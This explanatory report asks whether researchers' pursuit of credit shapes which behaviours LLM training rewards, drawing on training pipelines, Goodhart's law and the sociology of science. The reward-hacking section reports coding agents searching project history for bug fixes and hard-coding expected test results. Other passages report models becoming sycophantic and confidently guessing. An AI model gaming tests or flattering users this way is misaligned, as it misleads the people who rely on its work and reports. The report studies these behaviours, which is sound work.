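# How researchers' career incentives shape which model behaviors get rewarded in training

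## How a model's behavior comes to be rewarded, and who makes the choices

A large language model is a computer program that writes text one small piece at a time. Its developers first train it to predict text, then train it further by rewarding some answers over others. This later training accounts for much of what a user notices, such as how long the answers are, how readily the model agrees, and whether it ever replies that it does not know. The people who choose what to reward are mostly researchers and engineers, whose career prospects depend partly on credit. Credit is recognition by peers for a result, and a researcher can turn it into jobs, pay, funding or influence. This report examines the claim that the search for credit affects what these people choose to reward, and therefore how the models the public uses behave.

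To judge that claim, we need to know where in training a person's preferences can enter, which is easier to see by following a single request. Suppose a user asks a chatbot for the birthday of a scientist who is not famous. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* reports that a widely used chatbot, when asked for the birthday of one of the paper's co-authors, gave three different dates, all wrong. The chatbot could have replied that it did not know.

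### From predicted text to a rewarded answer

Training begins with pretraining, in which developers feed the model text and an algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers so that it gets better at predicting the next token, a word or a piece of one. The Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit laboratory, published nearly everything about one such run, which used up to 5.9 trillion tokens at this stage (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025, *Olmo 3*). A model learns from this text that "She was born on" continues with a date. It will still continue with a date if the right one appeared only once, or never, so invented birthdays can arise without researchers' career incentives playing any part. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) derived a lower bound on such errors for a simplified setting. If a fifth of birthdays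 appear exactly once in the training text, the pretrained model should get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong.

Even at this stage, people choose the text. Ettinger and colleagues gave extra weight to science and mathematics, and they attribute both better scores in those subjects and a slight decline in general knowledge to that emphasis.

Post-training is everything after pretraining, and it usually starts with worked examples. In supervised fine-tuning, developers show the model requests paired with good responses and train it to produce similar ones. If the examples include unanswerable questions with replies admitting that they can't be answered, the model can learn to reply that way, but somebody has to decide to include them. Ettinger and colleagues used about 2.27 million examples for the smaller of their two step-by-step reasoning models. Mathematics and code make up two thirds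 of them, and fewer than 4% come from WildChat, a collection of real people's conversations with a chatbot. That mix is sensible for a model meant to reason, but it leaves little room for requests like the one about the birthday.

Training then uses preference data, a record of which of two or more answers a person or a model judged better. Lambert, one of Olmo 3's developers, explains in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* how a laboratory buys this data. The laboratory and a vendor agree on detailed labeling instructions, including priorities and corner cases, and the vendor's workers choose between answers. A labeler might see two replies to the birthday question, one giving a confident date and the other admitting ignorance. The labeler may have no quick way to check the date, so the choice will depend heavily on the instructions, which somebody on the training team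 approved. Lambert also points out that the "chosen" answer only has to be better than the alternative shown, so both may be wrong.

Developers use many such choices to train a reward model, a second model that scores answers. They adjust it until the preferred answer in a pair tends to get the higher score. The reward model can then score far more answers than any team could read, and developers use those scores in reinforcement learning, which makes the chatbot more likely to give high-scoring answers. An alternative that needs less computation, direct preference optimization, trains the chatbot directly on the pairs, without a separate reward model.

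A laboratory can also build preference pairs without labelers. Ettinger and colleagues built many of theirs by giving each prompt to two existing models, one about fifty times larger than the other, and marking the larger model's answer as preferred. Nobody in that procedure decides that agreeing with users is good, yet *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) found that sycophantic agreement, going along with whatever the user believes, more than doubled in the smaller Olmo 3 model after the preference stage and persisted through reinforcement learning. How the pairs were built affected the result, presumably in a way the designers had not planned. Training only on pairs that a GPT model had judged produced less sycophantic agreement than training only on the large-against-small pairs.

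Many recent models finish training with reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which an automatic check, such as a matching answer or a passed test, replaces the judge. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, notes that developers of reasoning models and agents often skip preference tuning and go straight to it. For example, if the model gives eight answers to the birthday question and only one has the right date, that answer earns 1, the other seven earn 0, and the average is 1/8. A common family of methods compares each answer with the average of its group. The right date scores 7/8 above the average and becomes more likely, while the others score 1/8 below it and become less likely. If one of those seven was "I don't know," it is discouraged as much as the wrong dates are. And if none of the eight admits ignorance, no grading rule can encourage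 the admission, because reinforcement learning only reshapes attempts the model already makes.

People chose that grading rule and could have chosen another. According to *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025), almost all successful uses of reinforcement learning for reasoning grade answers only as right or wrong, which doesn't penalize guessing. The paper found that this training made models' confidence a worse guide to their accuracy, and that adding a score for well-judged confidence improved it. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) tracked an 8-billion-parameter model through right-or-wrong training on mathematics. Its average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98, and it became overconfident even where its answers were wrong. These figures come from one small model on contest problems and won't carry over to every chatbot, but the direction of the change is what we would expect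 from the arithmetic above.

Ettinger and colleagues also chose the tasks, assembling roughly 100,000 reinforcement learning prompts covering mathematics, coding, instruction following and general chat. A request for somebody's birthday fits only under general chat, where a language model judges the responses.

Finally, someone picks a version to release. Training produces checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved at different moments or with different settings. After supervised fine-tuning, the Olmo 3 team picked its best candidates by benchmark score, asked them a set of informal "vibe-test" questions, and merged two checkpoints into one. If the scores count only right answers, a candidate that guesses at birthdays will score higher than one that declines to answer.

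### What benchmarks do inside a laboratory

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare models. A leaderboard is a public ranking of models by benchmark score or by human votes. The state of the art is the best published score at a given time. Developers use these numbers every day, long before a model is announced, though outsiders who see them in launch announcements may assume that models are tested only once they are finished.

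Lambert says in *Lecture 12*, part of a course that accompanies the textbook, that laboratories use benchmark numbers to choose data mixes, training settings and which checkpoint to release. According to the lecture, they work to raise their scores on about fifty evaluations, a practice called hillclimbing, and publish a subset at the end. One slide calls evaluations "more of a training target than a monitoring lens."

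To choose its mix of worked examples, the Olmo 3 team started with a base of 100,000 and added up to 100,000 more from one category at a time. Examples of requests with exact constraints raised the score on IFEval, a test of following precise instructions, from 35.7 to 70.4, but lowered the score on a coding benchmark from 35.4 to 25.0. The team generally found that each category helped on at least one benchmark, so the final mix included some of each. A category that improved none of the benchmarks would have lacked this reason for inclusion, even if it helped users.

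A later decision involved a clearer trade-off. After the first release, the team ran reinforcement learning on the larger reasoning model for another 21 days. Its score on IFBench, a harder test of following instructions, rose from 47.6 to 68.1, while its score on AlpacaEval, in which a language model judges chat answers, fell from 74.2 to 69.1. The team released the result as Olmo 3.1 and presented it as the strongest fully open thinking model to date. The choice is easy to defend, since most other scores held steady or rose, but the team still had to decide that a lower AlpacaEval score was acceptable.

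Ettinger and colleagues used one suite of benchmarks both to pick checkpoints in post-training and to fill the headline table of their public report. This bears on whether career incentives shape training, because a number that helps a researcher choose between two training runs can later earn that researcher credit, and an outsider cannot easily tell which purpose came first. The double use also has ordinary reasons, since a team with dozens of runs to compare cannot read thousands of answers from each. Ettinger and colleagues limited the problem by holding back four benchmarks for the pretrained model and not running them until release. Lambert complains that nobody in the wider industry discloses which public benchmarks a laboratory held back and which it optimized for.

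### Goodhart's law and reward hacking

Benchmark scores and reward models are both stand-ins for something harder to measure. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* explains that developers want to know how helpful or accurate a response is, but finding out requires people to check it carefully, so developers train a model to predict those people's verdicts. The economist Charles Goodhart warned that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once somebody uses it for control. The popular version of Goodhart's law is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

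Lambert describes how, early in training, a model's score rises and the model also improves by the standard the developers care about. Past some point, the score keeps rising but the model gets worse by that standard. This differs from memorizing the training examples, because the model really does get better at earning the score, but the score is an imperfect measure of what the developers want. Lambert's examples include wordy, confident-sounding answers that score well without being more helpful. A made-up birthday stated confidently is a similar case.

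Reward hacking is behavior that earns reward without doing what the reward's designers meant to encourage. The clearest cases come from programming agents. On SWE-bench, models have to fix real software bugs. According to Lambert, in 24% of its attempts one open model searched the project's history for the later change that had fixed the bug. Other agents have written the expected test results directly into the code.

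Goodhart's law applies to people as much as to algorithms. A researcher who tries five data mixes and keeps the one with the highest score is also optimizing that score, though more slowly than an algorithm would, and can also end up with a higher score and a worse model. Either kind of optimization can cause this without a career motive, wherever the measure is imperfect and the pressure to improve it is strong. A laboratory whose staff cared nothing for recognition would still face the problem, so a long list of wrongly rewarded behaviors would not show that ambition caused any of them.

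### The claim in five premises

To get from ambition to behavior, the career claim needs five premises:

1. Researchers choose their work partly for credit.
2. Credit follows results that peers can see and compare.
3. Researchers therefore favor evaluations, data and rewards that yield such results.
4. Training instills the behavior that developers reward.
5. The resulting behavior differs from what developers would have rewarded without the career motive.

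Any of these premises can be false while others are true. If product managers write the labeling instructions, researchers might have little effect on a chatbot's manner, however much they want credit. Premise 3 would then be false for preference data, though it might be true for the choice of benchmarks. Credit might also go to work that is hard to compare, such as an elegant explanation, and researchers who wanted credit would then have no special reason to pursue high scores.

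Premise 4 is not about careers, and experimenters can test it directly. The rise in confidence under right-or-wrong grading supports it, but the growth of sycophancy in Olmo 3 complicates it, because training instilled a behavior that nobody had set out to reward. If such side effects are common, a researcher's motives may explain the choice of reward but rather little of the resulting behavior.

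The whole argument is also less likely to hold than any single premise. If each of the five premises has an 80% chance of being true, and they are independent, the chance that all five are true is about one in three.

Premise 5 is the hardest to establish because it requires comparing existing models with ones that nobody trained. A company that did not care what other researchers thought would still want high scores if its customers read leaderboards, and a team short of time would still prefer answers that a program can check. Profit and convenience alone could therefore produce a chatbot that invents the same birthday.

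## Why scientists seek credit and what that does to their work

Sociologists, philosophers and economists have studied for decades how scientists compete for recognition. Their findings let us test the first premise of the career claim, that researchers choose their work partly for credit. They also give some idea of when the competition improves research and when it makes it worse.

### What scientists want from one another

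Isaac Newton and Gottfried Leibniz fought for years over which of them had invented calculus. The sociologist Robert Merton collected many such quarrels in *Priorities in Scientific Discovery* (1957). He attributed them to the norms of science rather than to vanity, because they drew in people who were otherwise modest and onlookers who had nothing to gain. Science, he argued, values originality above all, but anyone may use a published result, so its discoverer can own only the recognition for having found it. The resulting norm, the priority rule, gives credit for a discovery to whoever made it first.

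Credit doesn't follow merit exactly, however. Merton's *The Matthew Effect in Science* (1968) drew on interviews with Nobel laureates, who repeatedly said that famous scientists get too much credit for their work and unknown ones too little. One physicist remembered his irritation when famous people got the credit for things he had also worked out. Now that he was famous, he suspected that he was getting credit for other people's ideas. Merton called this pattern the Matthew effect, after the verse in the Gospel of Matthew about giving more to those who already have. He believed the laureates partly because they were admitting to an unearned advantage.

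The extra attention and credit that well-known scientists get has some use, since any one chemist read only about half a percent of the articles in chemistry journals, and a familiar name helps readers choose. But the advantage also compounds, because honored scientists get better facilities, which help them do more work and earn more honors. Merton noted that nobody has to intend this.

Bruno Latour and Steve Woolgar doubted that scientists were seeking recognition. For *Laboratory Life* (1979), they observed a biology laboratory, where they heard people mention credit almost daily. Yet when they asked twenty scientists why they had joined the laboratory or chosen a problem or method, none cited the availability of credit. They also suspected that the staff talked about credit more than usual because sociologists were listening and some recent disputes still upset people.

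Latour and Woolgar proposed that scientists accumulate credibility, meaning the ability to go on doing science. Money pays for equipment, equipment produces data, data support a paper, and a paper that others believe helps bring in the next grant. Their example is a researcher they call Dietrich, who after ten years had no awards and fewer than eight citations a year. His career had failed if he was after recognition, but he had gained credibility by moving from an uncrowded area of enzyme research into the study of peptides, where the same amount of work had far more impact. German institutions were now offering him space, technicians and independence. Latour and Woolgar stress that this cycle doesn't depend on motive, since a scientist who wants to relieve suffering needs the next grant as much as one who wants tenure does.

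The French sociologist Pierre Bourdieu saw science as more of a struggle. In *La spécificité du champ scientifique et les conditions sociales du progrès* (1975), he described scientists as competing for an authority that combines technical ability and social power, in a market where their only customers tend to be their competitors. In *The Peculiar History of Scientific Reason* (1991), he divided a scientist's capital into the recognition that competitors grant for solving problems they consider important and the authority that an institution confers, for example through a university post. Recognition tends to turn into institutional authority over time, and colleagues who know a scientist's rank then find it hard to judge the work separately.

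Bourdieu denied that scientists usually calculate how to gain credit. In his account, they acquire a feel for which problems are worth working on, as a player does for a game, and this tends to lead them toward ones where they are likely to succeed. A scientist who moves to a field with better prospects may sincerely experience the move as a change of conviction. Latour and Woolgar complained that Bourdieu ignored the content of science and so could not explain why competitors read each other's papers. They argued that scientists need reliable results from others to produce their own.

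Merton thought that scientists want recognition because their institutions teach them to value it. Bourdieu thought that they pursue it mostly without calculating, and Latour and Woolgar thought that they need not want it at all. Interviews won't settle this disagreement, because people may not know or may not admit why they chose a problem. But premise 1 requires only that researchers' choices respond to credit, and Dietrich's choices did on all three accounts. A researcher's sincere statement that they never thought about credit is therefore weak evidence against the premise. Better evidence would come from comparing people who do similar work but differ in how much they gain from being first.

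### How competition for credit can help

In *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, Kitcher (1990) showed how competition for credit among scientists could be good for science. He imagined chemists looking for the structure of an important molecule, who can either study X-ray photographs or guess and build models. Everyone agrees that the X-ray method is more promising. If every chemist therefore chooses it and it fails, nobody finds the structure.

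In Kitcher's simplest version, a method with n people working on it succeeds with probability p(1 − e^(−kn)), where p is the chance of success with unlimited staff and k measures how quickly extra people help. He assumes that the two methods can't both succeed, so their chances add up. With twenty chemists, p = 0.5 for X-rays, p = 0.3 for models and k = 0.2, the chance that somebody finds the structure is 49% if everyone uses X-rays. The best division, with eleven on X-rays and nine on models, raises it to just under 70%.

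Now suppose that the chemists care only about winning a prize for finding the structure, and that everyone using the successful method is equally likely to win it. If all twenty use X-rays, each has about a 2.5% chance of the prize. A chemist who switches to models would be the only one using that method and would have a 5.4% chance, so it makes sense to switch. Others follow until fourteen are using X-rays and six are building models, at which point nobody can improve their chance by switching. The chance that somebody finds the structure is now 68%, close to the best possible, although none of the chemists was trying to help the group.

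Kitcher's prize-seekers do less well when a method needs many people before it produces anything. A lone chemist then gains nothing by switching to it, so a large community can stay stuck on the popular method. Kitcher suggested that laboratory directors could solve this by bringing their graduate students when they switch, which gives the neglected method enough people at once.

Strevens (2003), in *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science*, used similar reasoning to explain why runners-up in science get so little credit. A second team that makes the same discovery usually adds little for society. A rule that credits only the first team discourages researchers from joining a program where they would mostly duplicate other people's work.

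Strevens (2013), in *Herding and the quest for credit*, later examined how the rule might fall short of this ideal. Ryan Muldoon and Michael Weisberg raised a more basic objection, summarized in *Division of Cognitive Labor*, a page about their project. Kitcher's and Strevens's models assume that scientists know how everyone else is distributed across methods and what each method's chances of success are. Real scientists know neither very well, and Muldoon and Weisberg found that slightly weakening these two key assumptions produced qualitatively different behavior. Kitcher had defended his probabilities as an idealization of ordinary judgments that a method is overcrowded or neglected, but Muldoon and Weisberg's result suggests that the accuracy of those judgments matters a good deal.

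More important for the career claim, Kitcher also assumed that everyone could recognize whether an answer was correct, so a chemist could win the prize only by being right. Where colleagues can't easily tell good work from bad, a researcher may be able to earn the same credit with less care.

### What racing does to quality

In *Race to the Bottom* (2025), the economists Ryan Hill and Carolyn Stein looked for this in structural biology, where researchers work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. They used the Protein Data Bank, a public archive where scientists deposit their structures. Outsiders can use its records to estimate how long a team worked on a structure after collecting the data. The records also include standard measures of quality, such as how finely the data resolve the molecule and how well the finished model fits the data.

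Hill and Stein estimated how much credit scientists could expect for solving a protein's structure before anyone had solved it. They used what biologists already knew about each protein to predict how many citations its structure would attract. More teams competed to solve the structures with the highest predicted citations, and those teams finished faster and produced lower-quality structures. We would want these structures to be of higher quality, since other scientists are most likely to use them.

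Important proteins may be harder to study, which could also explain the lower quality of work on them. To check this, Hill and Stein looked at structural genomics consortia, whose job was to fill in the catalog of protein structures and whose staff depended less on publishing first. If difficulty were the only cause, the link between a protein's promise and low quality should have been about as strong in these groups, but it was weaker. The consortia may have differed from university laboratories in other ways, such as equipment or choice of proteins. Still, the comparison is about as close as we can get to observing the same work under weaker career incentives, and it supports premise 1.

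The penalty for losing a race is smaller than the priority rule suggests. In *Scooped!* (2025), Hill and Stein compared teams that had been working on the same protein structure at the same time. The losing team's paper was 18% less likely to appear in a leading journal and received about 20% fewer citations. Teams still rush for promising proteins, even though the loser keeps most of the credit it would have received for finishing first. They also do so in a field with unusually good public measures of quality. In a field without them, cutting corners would be harder to detect and might be more tempting.

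In *Why the Reward Structure of Science Makes Reproducibility Problems Inevitable* (2018), the philosopher Remco Heesen models a scientist who wants credit and decides how to trade speed against the chance that a result will hold up when others repeat the work. In the model, reviewers can only partly tell which results will hold up, and the scientist gets credit for publishing a result whether or not it does.

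Suppose a careful study takes four months and holds up 90% of the time, a quick one takes two months and holds up 60% of the time, and journals accept both. In a year, a careful scientist publishes three results, of which on average 2.7 hold up and 0.3 don't. A quick scientist publishes six, of which 3.6 hold up and 2.4 don't. The quick scientist gets twice the credit. But if each false result wastes as much of other people's effort as a true one saves, the careful scientist's net contribution is worth 2.4 true results and the quick one's is worth 1.2.

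This depends on how much harm a false result does. If colleagues could ignore false results without any harm, the quick scientist would be more useful as well as more famous, because 3.6 true results are better than 2.7. Heesen's argument therefore applies best where errors are harmful and hard to spot. He concluded that philosophers should be less optimistic about the reward structure of science, but his argument is compatible with Kitcher's, because credit could spread researchers sensibly across problems and still make each of them hurry.

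### When only one of two tasks earns credit

In these cases researchers give up quality for speed, but the same trade-off can arise between any two tasks that compete for time. The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom set out the general theory in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991). In their model, an employee has several tasks, and the employer can measure the results of only some of them. If the employer pays more for the measured results, the employee works harder on those tasks and has less time and energy for the rest. A teacher whose pay depends on pupils' test scores, for example, may spend less time encouraging their curiosity.

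Suppose a researcher at an AI company has ten hours a week to divide between raising the model's score on a benchmark and checking that its answers are honest, for instance that it admits when it doesn't know somebody's birthday. The first hour on either task is worth 10 points to users, the second 9, and so on down to 1 for the tenth. The researcher cares about users and would spend five hours on each task if no credit were at stake.

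If peers notice the score but can't see the checking, credit makes a point gained through the score worth more to the researcher than a point gained through checking. If it is worth twice as much, the seventh hour on the score is worth 4 × 2 = 8 to the researcher, while a fourth hour of checking is worth 7. The researcher therefore spends seven hours on the score and three on checking. Stronger credit shifts more hours from checking to the score.

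| Worth of a score point to the researcher, compared with a checking point | Hours on score | Hours on checking | Value to users from score | Value to users from checking | Total value to users |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 5 | 5 | 40 | 40 | 80 |
| 2 times | 7 | 3 | 49 | 27 | 76 |
| 4 times | 8 | 2 | 52 | 19 | 71 |
| 12 times | 10 | 0 | 55 | 0 | 55 |

A manager who looked only at the score would see it rise steadily from 40 to 55, while the total value to users fell by almost a third. Throughout, the researcher cares about honest answers and does nothing dishonest.

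The result depends on the assumptions. If credit led the researcher to work fourteen hours instead of ten, they might do some of the checking they had dropped. If checking also turned up errors in the training data, and fixing them raised the score, the two tasks would compete less. And if users cared much more about what the benchmark tests than about honesty, the shift would be an improvement. Under this theory, credit does harm only where the neglected task matters and does little to help the rewarded one.

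By the same logic, Holmström and Milgrom suggest that an employer can weaken the reward for the measured task, even though people will then work less on it. The employer can also give the two tasks to different people, so that whoever does the checking loses nothing by neglecting the score. Measuring the checking as well would create another measure open to Goodhart's law.

### How poor methods spread without bad faith

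The researcher in that example responds to credit. Suppose instead that four researchers each have the habit described in one row of the table, and that no reward would change it. If their company promotes whoever gets the highest score, it will promote the one who never checks for honesty. New employees will then learn the job from that person. After a few rounds of promotion, hardly anyone at the company checks, though nobody has changed their behavior to get ahead.

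Paul Smaldino and Richard McElreath modeled this process for science as a whole in *The Natural Selection of Bad Science* (2016). They simulated 100 laboratories testing hypotheses, only one in ten of which is true. At the start, a laboratory detects a true effect 80% of the time and reports a false one as true 5% of the time. Out of 1,000 hypotheses, it would confirm 80 of the 100 true ones and 45 of the 900 false ones, so about 36% of its positive findings would be wrong.

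Laboratories in the basic simulation get credit only for positive findings, because journals don't want negative ones. They differ in how much effort they put into avoiding mistakes. A laboratory that puts in less effort tests more hypotheses in the same time and gets more false positives, and both increase its publications. At regular intervals, an old laboratory closes and one that has published a lot produces a successor, much as a successful professor's students start their own laboratories. The successor inherits its parent's methods with small random changes.

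Smaldino and McElreath found that effort fell over the generations almost to the lowest level they allowed. At that level, with the ability to detect true effects held at 80%, a laboratory wrongly confirms two thirds of the false hypotheses it tests. Out of 1,000 hypotheses, it would report 80 true findings and 600 false ones, so 88% of its positive findings would be wrong. The simulated laboratories couldn't have chosen this outcome, because Smaldino and McElreath gave them no ability to plan. The researchers then let laboratories repeat one another's studies and penalized those whose findings failed to replicate. This slowed the decline but didn't stop it, since some careless laboratories still escaped detection and published more than the careful ones.

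The simulation shows only what follows from its assumptions, chiefly that laboratories pass on their methods, that output determines which laboratories have successors, and that care reduces output. Smaldino and McElreath also reviewed sixty years of statistical power in the behavioral sciences, meaning the chance that a study will detect a real effect. For small effects, average power was only 24%, and it had not improved despite repeated warnings. This fits their account, but low power could also reflect the cost of running larger studies. The model would also lead us to expect methods to get worse over time, whereas power stayed low throughout.

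Their model separates two easily confused explanations, motive and selection. In the first, a researcher wants credit and acts to get it. In the second, institutions hire, fund and imitate those who have earned credit, whatever those people wanted. The Matthew effect can speed up selection by giving early winners more resources and students. *The Matthew Effect in Science* refers to "processes of social selection" that concentrate resources and talent.

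Some scientists dislike explanations of this kind because they seem to excuse misconduct. The psychologist Tal Yarkoni objects to them in the essay *No, it's not The Incentives—it's you*. One of Yarkoni's examples is Diederik Stapel, a social psychologist who invented data and later spoke of the pressure to publish, while insisting that his mistakes had not come from selfish ends. Yarkoni is surely right that pressure doesn't excuse fabrication, since most people under the same pressure don't fabricate. But incentives can still help explain misconduct, because a university that rewards striking results may end up with more people like Stapel, even if each is fully responsible for what he did.

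Readers had a similar argument in the comments on Gelman (2016), *The Natural Selection of Bad Science*, a blog post about Smaldino and McElreath's paper. One wrote that the problem will be very hard to solve if we absolve individuals of responsibility. Another replied that people who are criticized only dig in, and that leading by example may work better. The second reader published the data behind every paper but knew only one or two others in psychology and linguistics who did. In Smaldino and McElreath's model, a good example spreads only if the people who set it also get jobs and students.

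Because of selection, the career claim could hold even if premise 1 were false. Companies that hired and promoted people for results their peers admired would gradually fill up with people whose habits produce such results, even if those people cared nothing for credit. Motive and selection predict different responses to a change in rewards. If motive is the main cause, researchers already in their jobs should start to work differently soon after a company stops rewarding high scores. If selection is the main cause, they should carry on much as before, and the work should change only as the company hires new people and they learn different habits.

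## How benchmark scores came to earn credit in machine learning

Premise 2 of the career claim is that researchers earn credit for results their peers can see and compare. In machine learning, benchmark scores are the easiest results to compare. But for roughly the first thirty years of artificial intelligence research, there were few such scores, and researchers won money and fame in other ways.

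### A contest with a hidden test

DARPA, the research agency of the US Defense Department, was the field's main patron in those decades. *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture* (Koch and Peterson, 2024) uses archives and 45 interviews to reconstruct how the agency chose what to fund. At first, it funded people rather than projects. It gave MIT $2.2 million in 1963, and leading groups at MIT, Stanford and Carnegie Mellon continued to receive two or three million dollars a year with few conditions. The officials in charge often lacked the expertise to judge the work. According to a history that DARPA commissioned, they watched speakers for signs of nervousness and took their cue from the other grantees in the room.

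Researchers demonstrated their programs on puzzles and made large promises. Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, predicted in 1957 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. In the 1980s, investors had high hopes for expert systems, programs that reason from facts and rules that people enter by hand. These failed on complex problems, and much of the money for AI disappeared. Credit in this period did not depend on comparable results, so premise 2 can't be true of scientists in general. If it holds in machine learning today, the way the field gives credit must have changed.

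Speech recognition had a bad reputation. John Pierce, an executive at Bell Labs, wrote in 1969 that it attracted money much as schemes for turning water into gasoline did. In 1985 Allen Sears, a DARPA official with a small budget, proposed a contest that would show what the agency was getting for its money. The method became known as the common task framework. The organizers choose a task, such as transcribing speech, and give every team the same recordings and correct transcripts to build a program with. They then test the programs on recordings the teams have never seen and pick the winner by a fixed rule, such as the percentage of words transcribed correctly. The test recordings have to be hidden because a program that had memorized the shared transcripts would score perfectly on them and fail on anything new. Under Sears's plan the winner got the grant, but every team had to share its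 methods.

In 1987, Charles Wayne, another DARPA official, ran the first contest, which scored systems by a crude count of correct words. Carnegie Mellon entered a system built on hand-written rules, and the company BBN Technologies entered a statistical model of a kind that some linguists had dismissed as "dumb engineering." The statistical model won narrowly. The next year it won by a wide margin against a larger field, and the results settled an argument that years of theoretical debate had not.

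Funders liked the contests because officials who couldn't follow the theory could still understand a percentage score. Researchers had less reason to like them. One complained to the linguist Mark Liberman that it was like being back in first grade, but people took part because money was scarce. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) partly attributes the shortage of money to conventional AI's poor showing in 1987, whereas Koch and Peterson place the disappointment before the contest. Sears made his proposal two years before the contest, which favors their version.

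### From prize money to peer credit

At this stage a good score brought money from an outside funder, which isn't the same as recognition from peers. Scores began to earn that recognition as researchers took over the method themselves. According to the textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a graduate student named David Aha created a repository of datasets in the late 1980s that anyone could download. Researchers could now split a dataset into training and test portions and rank their algorithms without waiting for a contest. They also lost some of the original protection, because anyone who has the test data can try as many times as they like.

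Conferences started to host competitions, and leaderboards tracked the best score on each task. Koch and Peterson report that a state-of-the-art result eventually became necessary, though not sufficient, for acceptance at the major conferences. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) borrows the phrase "iron rule" for the convention that researchers must justify a new method by beating the best existing score.

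That rule has exceptions, so it does not settle premise 2 for published research. In the position paper *There Are Futures That Benchmark-Driven AI Cannot See*, Lotfi, Iranmanesh and colleagues (2026) point to the 2014 paper that introduced generative adversarial networks, which produce realistic images by training two networks against each other. The 2014 paper did not claim that its samples were better than those of existing methods. One reviewer doubted that it was strong enough, but the conference accepted it, and it became one of the most cited papers in the field.

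The most famous benchmark victory came in 2012, in a contest to classify photographs from ImageNet, a collection of 1.3 million labeled images. A neural network called AlexNet made far fewer errors than its rivals. Its design was nearly the same as a 1989 network's, but its developers trained it on graphics cards, which let them give it 60 million adjustable numbers instead of about 10,000. Andrew Gordon Wilson, a machine learning researcher interviewed for *Perspectives on the State and Future of Deep Learning* (2023), recalls that there had been a lot of stigma around deep learning, and thinks it took a striking result on a benchmark everybody understood to change people's minds. Scores are attractive as a source of credit partly because researchers can earn it with an unfashionable idea, even though the Matthew effect favors people who are already well known.

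After 2012, deep learning went from being unfashionable to being nearly the only approach. Koch and Peterson counted publications on five approaches in a collection of 90,000 AI papers. Those on deep learning surged from 2013, while those on the other approaches stayed flat even as the field grew rapidly. They attribute this partly to career incentives. If a contribution counts only when it sets a record, the safest choice is to improve the current best method slightly, with as few resources as possible.

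They also give reasons that have little to do with credit. Larger networks kept getting better, and companies such as Google and Facebook had the data and computers to build them. A researcher who only wanted a program that could recognize dogs would have switched to deep learning too. We would expect the same shift whether researchers were pursuing credit or whatever worked.

GLUE, which combines several tests of language understanding into one score, became language researchers' equivalent of ImageNet. In *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021) complain that researchers came to treat these two benchmarks as tests that any model must pass, and then as measures of general ability. Such overclaiming presumably increases the credit researchers can earn, since a record in "language understanding" sounds much more important than a record on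 a particular set of sentence puzzles.

### What researchers use, write and believe

In *Reduced, Reused and Recycled*, Koch, Denton and colleagues (2021) studied which datasets researchers used between 2015 and 2020. The study covered 43,140 papers, according to Koch's 2023 summary, and found that researchers were concentrating on fewer and fewer datasets. Elite universities and companies had produced most of the popular ones. Koch and colleagues describe progress on benchmarks as a form of social capital, which the field uses to motivate and evaluate individuals. They argue that a researcher gains credibility by competing on a famous dataset even when a less famous one would suit the problem better. They also see a Matthew effect for datasets and the institutions that create them, in which those already recognized gain more recognition.

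A separate analysis, *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* (2022), found much the same inequality. In a large public database of results, the top 10% of language datasets appeared in as many papers as the other 90% combined. In computer vision, the top 5% of datasets appeared in as many papers as the rest.

The concentration of research on a few datasets doesn't prove that credit is the reason for it. A dataset becomes more useful as more people use it, because their results are easier to compare, so researchers who cared only about honest comparison would also gather around a few datasets. So would researchers who wanted to avoid the expense of making their own.

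In *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research* (2022), Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues analyzed 100 highly cited papers line by line from two leading conferences, NeurIPS and ICML. Researchers most often justified their work by its performance, along with qualities such as generalization, efficiency and novelty. Only 15% of the papers connected the project to a need in society, and 1% discussed possible harms. The papers' ties to technology companies and elite universities also grew closer over time. The study does not show that people cite these papers because they emphasize performance, since it did not examine uncited papers, which may emphasize performance just as often.

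In a 2022 survey, *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?*, Julian Michael and colleagues asked language researchers for their opinions and had them guess how the other respondents would answer. The respondents greatly overestimated how much their colleagues believed in the usefulness of benchmarks. People who seek credit have to act on what they think their peers admire, so a field could keep chasing benchmark scores after most of its members had privately lost faith in them, as long as each author expected reviewers to want record scores.

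None of these studies compares how reviewers and employers treated papers of similar quality with and without a leading score, which would be a more direct test.

### Eight researchers on leaderboards

The closest thing to testimony about such pressure comes from *The Trust Paradox*, for which Sadeghi, Crisan and Lin (2026) interviewed eight computer science researchers about language model leaderboards. Five were doctoral students, two were postdoctoral researchers and one was a master's student. Three worked on natural language processing, two on human-computer interaction, two on systems or privacy, and one in another, interdisciplinary area. In interviews of 30 to 45 minutes, Sadeghi asked them how they had last chosen a model, whether a ranking had ever influenced a decision, and how much their field cared about using the top model. He then coded the transcripts and sent each person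 a summary to correct.

The three language researchers said that reviewers expect a comparison with the state of the art. One called it "a tradition." Nobody in the other fields reported this pressure. One human-computer interaction researcher explained that papers in that field may use models that aren't the newest. The researchers in systems and privacy said that their colleagues judge work by theoretical guarantees, such as a proof that a method protects private data. One participant described reviewers asking why a study hadn't used a larger model, even though no university laboratory could have afforded to run one.

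Sadeghi and colleagues recorded both distrust and use of rankings for six of their eight participants, though they say that all eight were skeptical of rankings and kept using them as a rough guide. Only three described using a leaderboard to narrow down their options, and five had barely heard of leaderboards before the study. Seven chose models mainly on the recommendation of people they knew, and seven were aware that companies can tune models to a fixed test. The paradox in the paper's title, that researchers rely on rankings they distrust, therefore seems to fit some participants much better than others.

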